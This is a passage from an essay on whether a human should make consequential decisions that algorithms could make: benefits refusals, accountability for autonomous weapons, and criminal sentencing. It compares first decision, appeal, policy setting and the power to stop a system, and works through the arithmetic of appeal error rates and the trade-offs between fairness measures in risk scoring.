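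Susienka's examples involve people who already owe each other something. A doctor has a duty of care to her patients, a judge owes defendants justice and respect, and citizens have duties to one another. Susienka thinks that if they hand decisions to a machine, they also diminish themselves, because they stop exercising the capacities that taking responsibility requires. She draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether we should follow it. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her may begin to doubt the law.

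That last point matters for accountability as well as dignity. An officer who refuses fifty people under a cruel rule can tell the director or a journalist what the rule does to them, but if a model applies the rule 4,000 times, there may be no witness to report its effects.

Susienka doubts that the power to override the machine is enough, because officials face pressure to go along with it and they remain distant from the person affected. Solove and Matsumi (2024) agree that people often review algorithmic output badly. They add that algorithms tend to rely on what is measurable, which changes the nature of the decision. If they are right, an overseer who starts from the model's answer may never consider what it left out.

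Susienka overstates her case when she writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A patient who is told she has a 90% chance of surviving an operation has learned something useful. Officers also judge a claimant partly by what they have learned from earlier claimants. Susienka is more persuasive when she says that people deserve to have their own circumstances considered, but a model that collected and used information about those circumstances would meet part of this demand.

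Her argument also requires more than a human name on the file, because an officer with forty seconds per claim bears almost no moral weight. Half an hour for each of the 10,000 claims would take about three full-time officers. An office could afford that, but the errors would be a more serious drawback than the salaries.

Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, and that someone from a group the courts have treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. She would allow this and leave the exact limits to public debate. So her argument gives the office little reason to force a human decision on the man the tired officer refused. But letting everyone choose would create a problem, because applicants would pick whichever decider was known to be more generous.

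### Who answers for a killing?

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strikes. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that fully autonomous weapons would leave nobody to hold accountable for unlawful deaths. A war crime requires intent, which a weapon doesn't have. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But if a weapon cannot commit a crime, its commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for, and he may not have been able to foresee what the weapon would do. Human Rights Watch accepted that a commander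 who deliberately used the weapon to kill civilians would be guilty. It also thought lawsuits would rarely help, because the law often protects armed forces and their suppliers from being sued, and victims may live far from the court.

The military lawyer Michael Schmitt had answered an earlier Human Rights Watch report in 2013. He argued that someone still decides to use the weapon and is responsible for that decision. The laws of war require those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions, so a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded town can be personally at fault, whatever the weapon then does. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no soldier has been found guilty.

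Schmitt's reply closes much of the gap in theory, but victims of war have few forums where they can bring claims. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm Ugandan forces had done between 1998 and 2003. Congo had brought the case in 1999, and the award went to the state, not directly to the victims.

Having a person choose a weapon's target makes a mistaken attack easier to explain, but punishment still depends on the willingness of states. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people and charged nobody with a crime, but investigators could ask the crew and their commanders what they had believed about the building and why. If an autonomous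 weapon had chosen the hospital, investigators could have questioned its designers and whoever set its target profile, but perhaps nobody else.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers, since they feel neither fear nor anger. If he turned out to be right, requiring a human decision-maker would lead to more civilian deaths. But Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in particular attacks, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare machines' errors with soldiers'.

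Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

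The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to this. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel also opposed binding measures, while around 100 countries supported the move to regulate. The expert group can still recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility was "still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the outcome a missed opportunity.

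The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This would not require a person to approve every shot, so a ship's defences could still fire at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could decide, provided that someone had limited what they may fire at. But nobody can appeal against or reverse a strike on a person, and few forums will examine it afterwards, so it matters more to get the decision right beforehand. That is a good reason for a human to choose the target, even if a commander and a state could answer for the weapon when no human had chosen it.

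### Four places for a person

A person can decide the case first, hear an appeal, set the policy, or hold the power to stop the system. The table compares these four roles on the three parts of the accountability argument: explaining the decision, answering to the person affected, and having something to lose.

| Where the person stands | What she can explain | What she can answer for | What she can lose |
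|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Her own reasons in this case | Her judgment of this person | Her post, if anyone notices a careless decision |
| Appeal | Why she upheld or changed the result, but not why the model reached it | Her own ruling, after hearing the person | Her post, if she handles appeals carelessly |
| Policy setting | Why the rule and the model suit cases of this kind | The effects on everyone, but not a judgment of one person | Her post, if a forum examines the totals |
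| Power to stop the system | Why she did or did not stop it | Harm that continued after she had warning | Her post, if she ignored the warning |

Only the first position fully satisfies Susienka. An appeal comes close if the officer hears the claimant and decides the case afresh, but only for people who appeal.

#### A benefits refusal

Refusals that follow a fixed rule, such as the savings limit, need a person only to set the policy.

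Stopping the system is useful when a fault is easier to see in the daily totals than in a single file. The office normally receives about four badly scanned letters a day. If forty arrive one morning, a clerk with the power to hold all refusals can prevent the harm without reading a claim, even though she could not explain any of the refusals.

Whether appeals to a person reduce errors depends on how accurate that person is and on who appeals. Suppose all 4,000 refused applicants appealed to an officer who is right 85% of the time. She would correct 170 of the 200 wrongful refusals but also pay 570 people whom the model had rightly refused, so the office would make 400 more errors. With everyone appealing, her review would reduce errors only if she were right more than 95% of the time. Appeals work better if people with good cases are more likely to appeal. If half of the wrongly refused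 and one in twenty of the rightly refused appealed, the same officer would correct 85 errors and add about 29.

In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, Huq gives the example of wealthy parents who contest grades their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers give in, the error rate rises. He therefore wants review to cover the tool's overall performance as well as single cases. The office can also improve its appeals by having the officer read the original letters and question the claimant, which gives her information the model did not have.

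This claimant's letter was unreadable, so it makes sense to put a person in the first position. When a claim depends on doctors who disagree, the office has to decide whether the explanation is worth the extra errors. I expect many claimants would say it is when the decision is a refusal, but the office could ask them.

#### A criminal sentence

Most of a criminal sentence, unlike a benefits decision, cannot be checked against a correct answer. A court can find out later whether someone reoffended, but not whether three years was the right punishment. Using a human instead of a machine therefore adds fewer measurable errors in sentencing than in benefits decisions, and the reasons for using a human are stronger. The state is depriving someone of liberty in the name of people who live under the same law, the judge may need to be merciful, and the defendant can ask the judge to explain the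 sentence.

The United States has already tried setting federal sentences largely by general policy. From 1987, federal judges had to apply guidelines that set a narrow range of months based on the offence and the defendant's record. The guidelines were meant to make sentences more consistent, and the commission that wrote them could defend them, but judges had little room to consider circumstances the guidelines did not cover. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory.

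Human review only on appeal would come too late for many defendants, because those who plead guilty in American courts often give up the right to appeal. The power to stop the system also matters, but someone must first define what counts as a fault. Susienka writes that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, has wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, though its owner rejects many of the criticisms.

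Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool calls high risk go on to reoffend, as do 20% of those it calls low risk. Each label then means the same thing in both groups. But if the tool calls 50 of 100 people in the first group high risk and 20 of 100 in the second, it wrongly labels 20 of the 60 people in the first group who would not have reoffended, compared with 8 of 72 in the second, which is three times the rate. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can give its labels the same meaning in both groups and also wrongly call people high risk, and wrongly call them low risk, at the same rates in both. Somebody has to choose between these kinds of fairness, and a legislature or a sentencing commission can be made to defend its choice in public.

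A judge should still decide the sentence in a criminal case. She can hear the defendant, write down a provisional sentence with her reasons, and only then look at the risk score. If the score changes her mind, she can say so in court, where the defendant's lawyer can challenge it.
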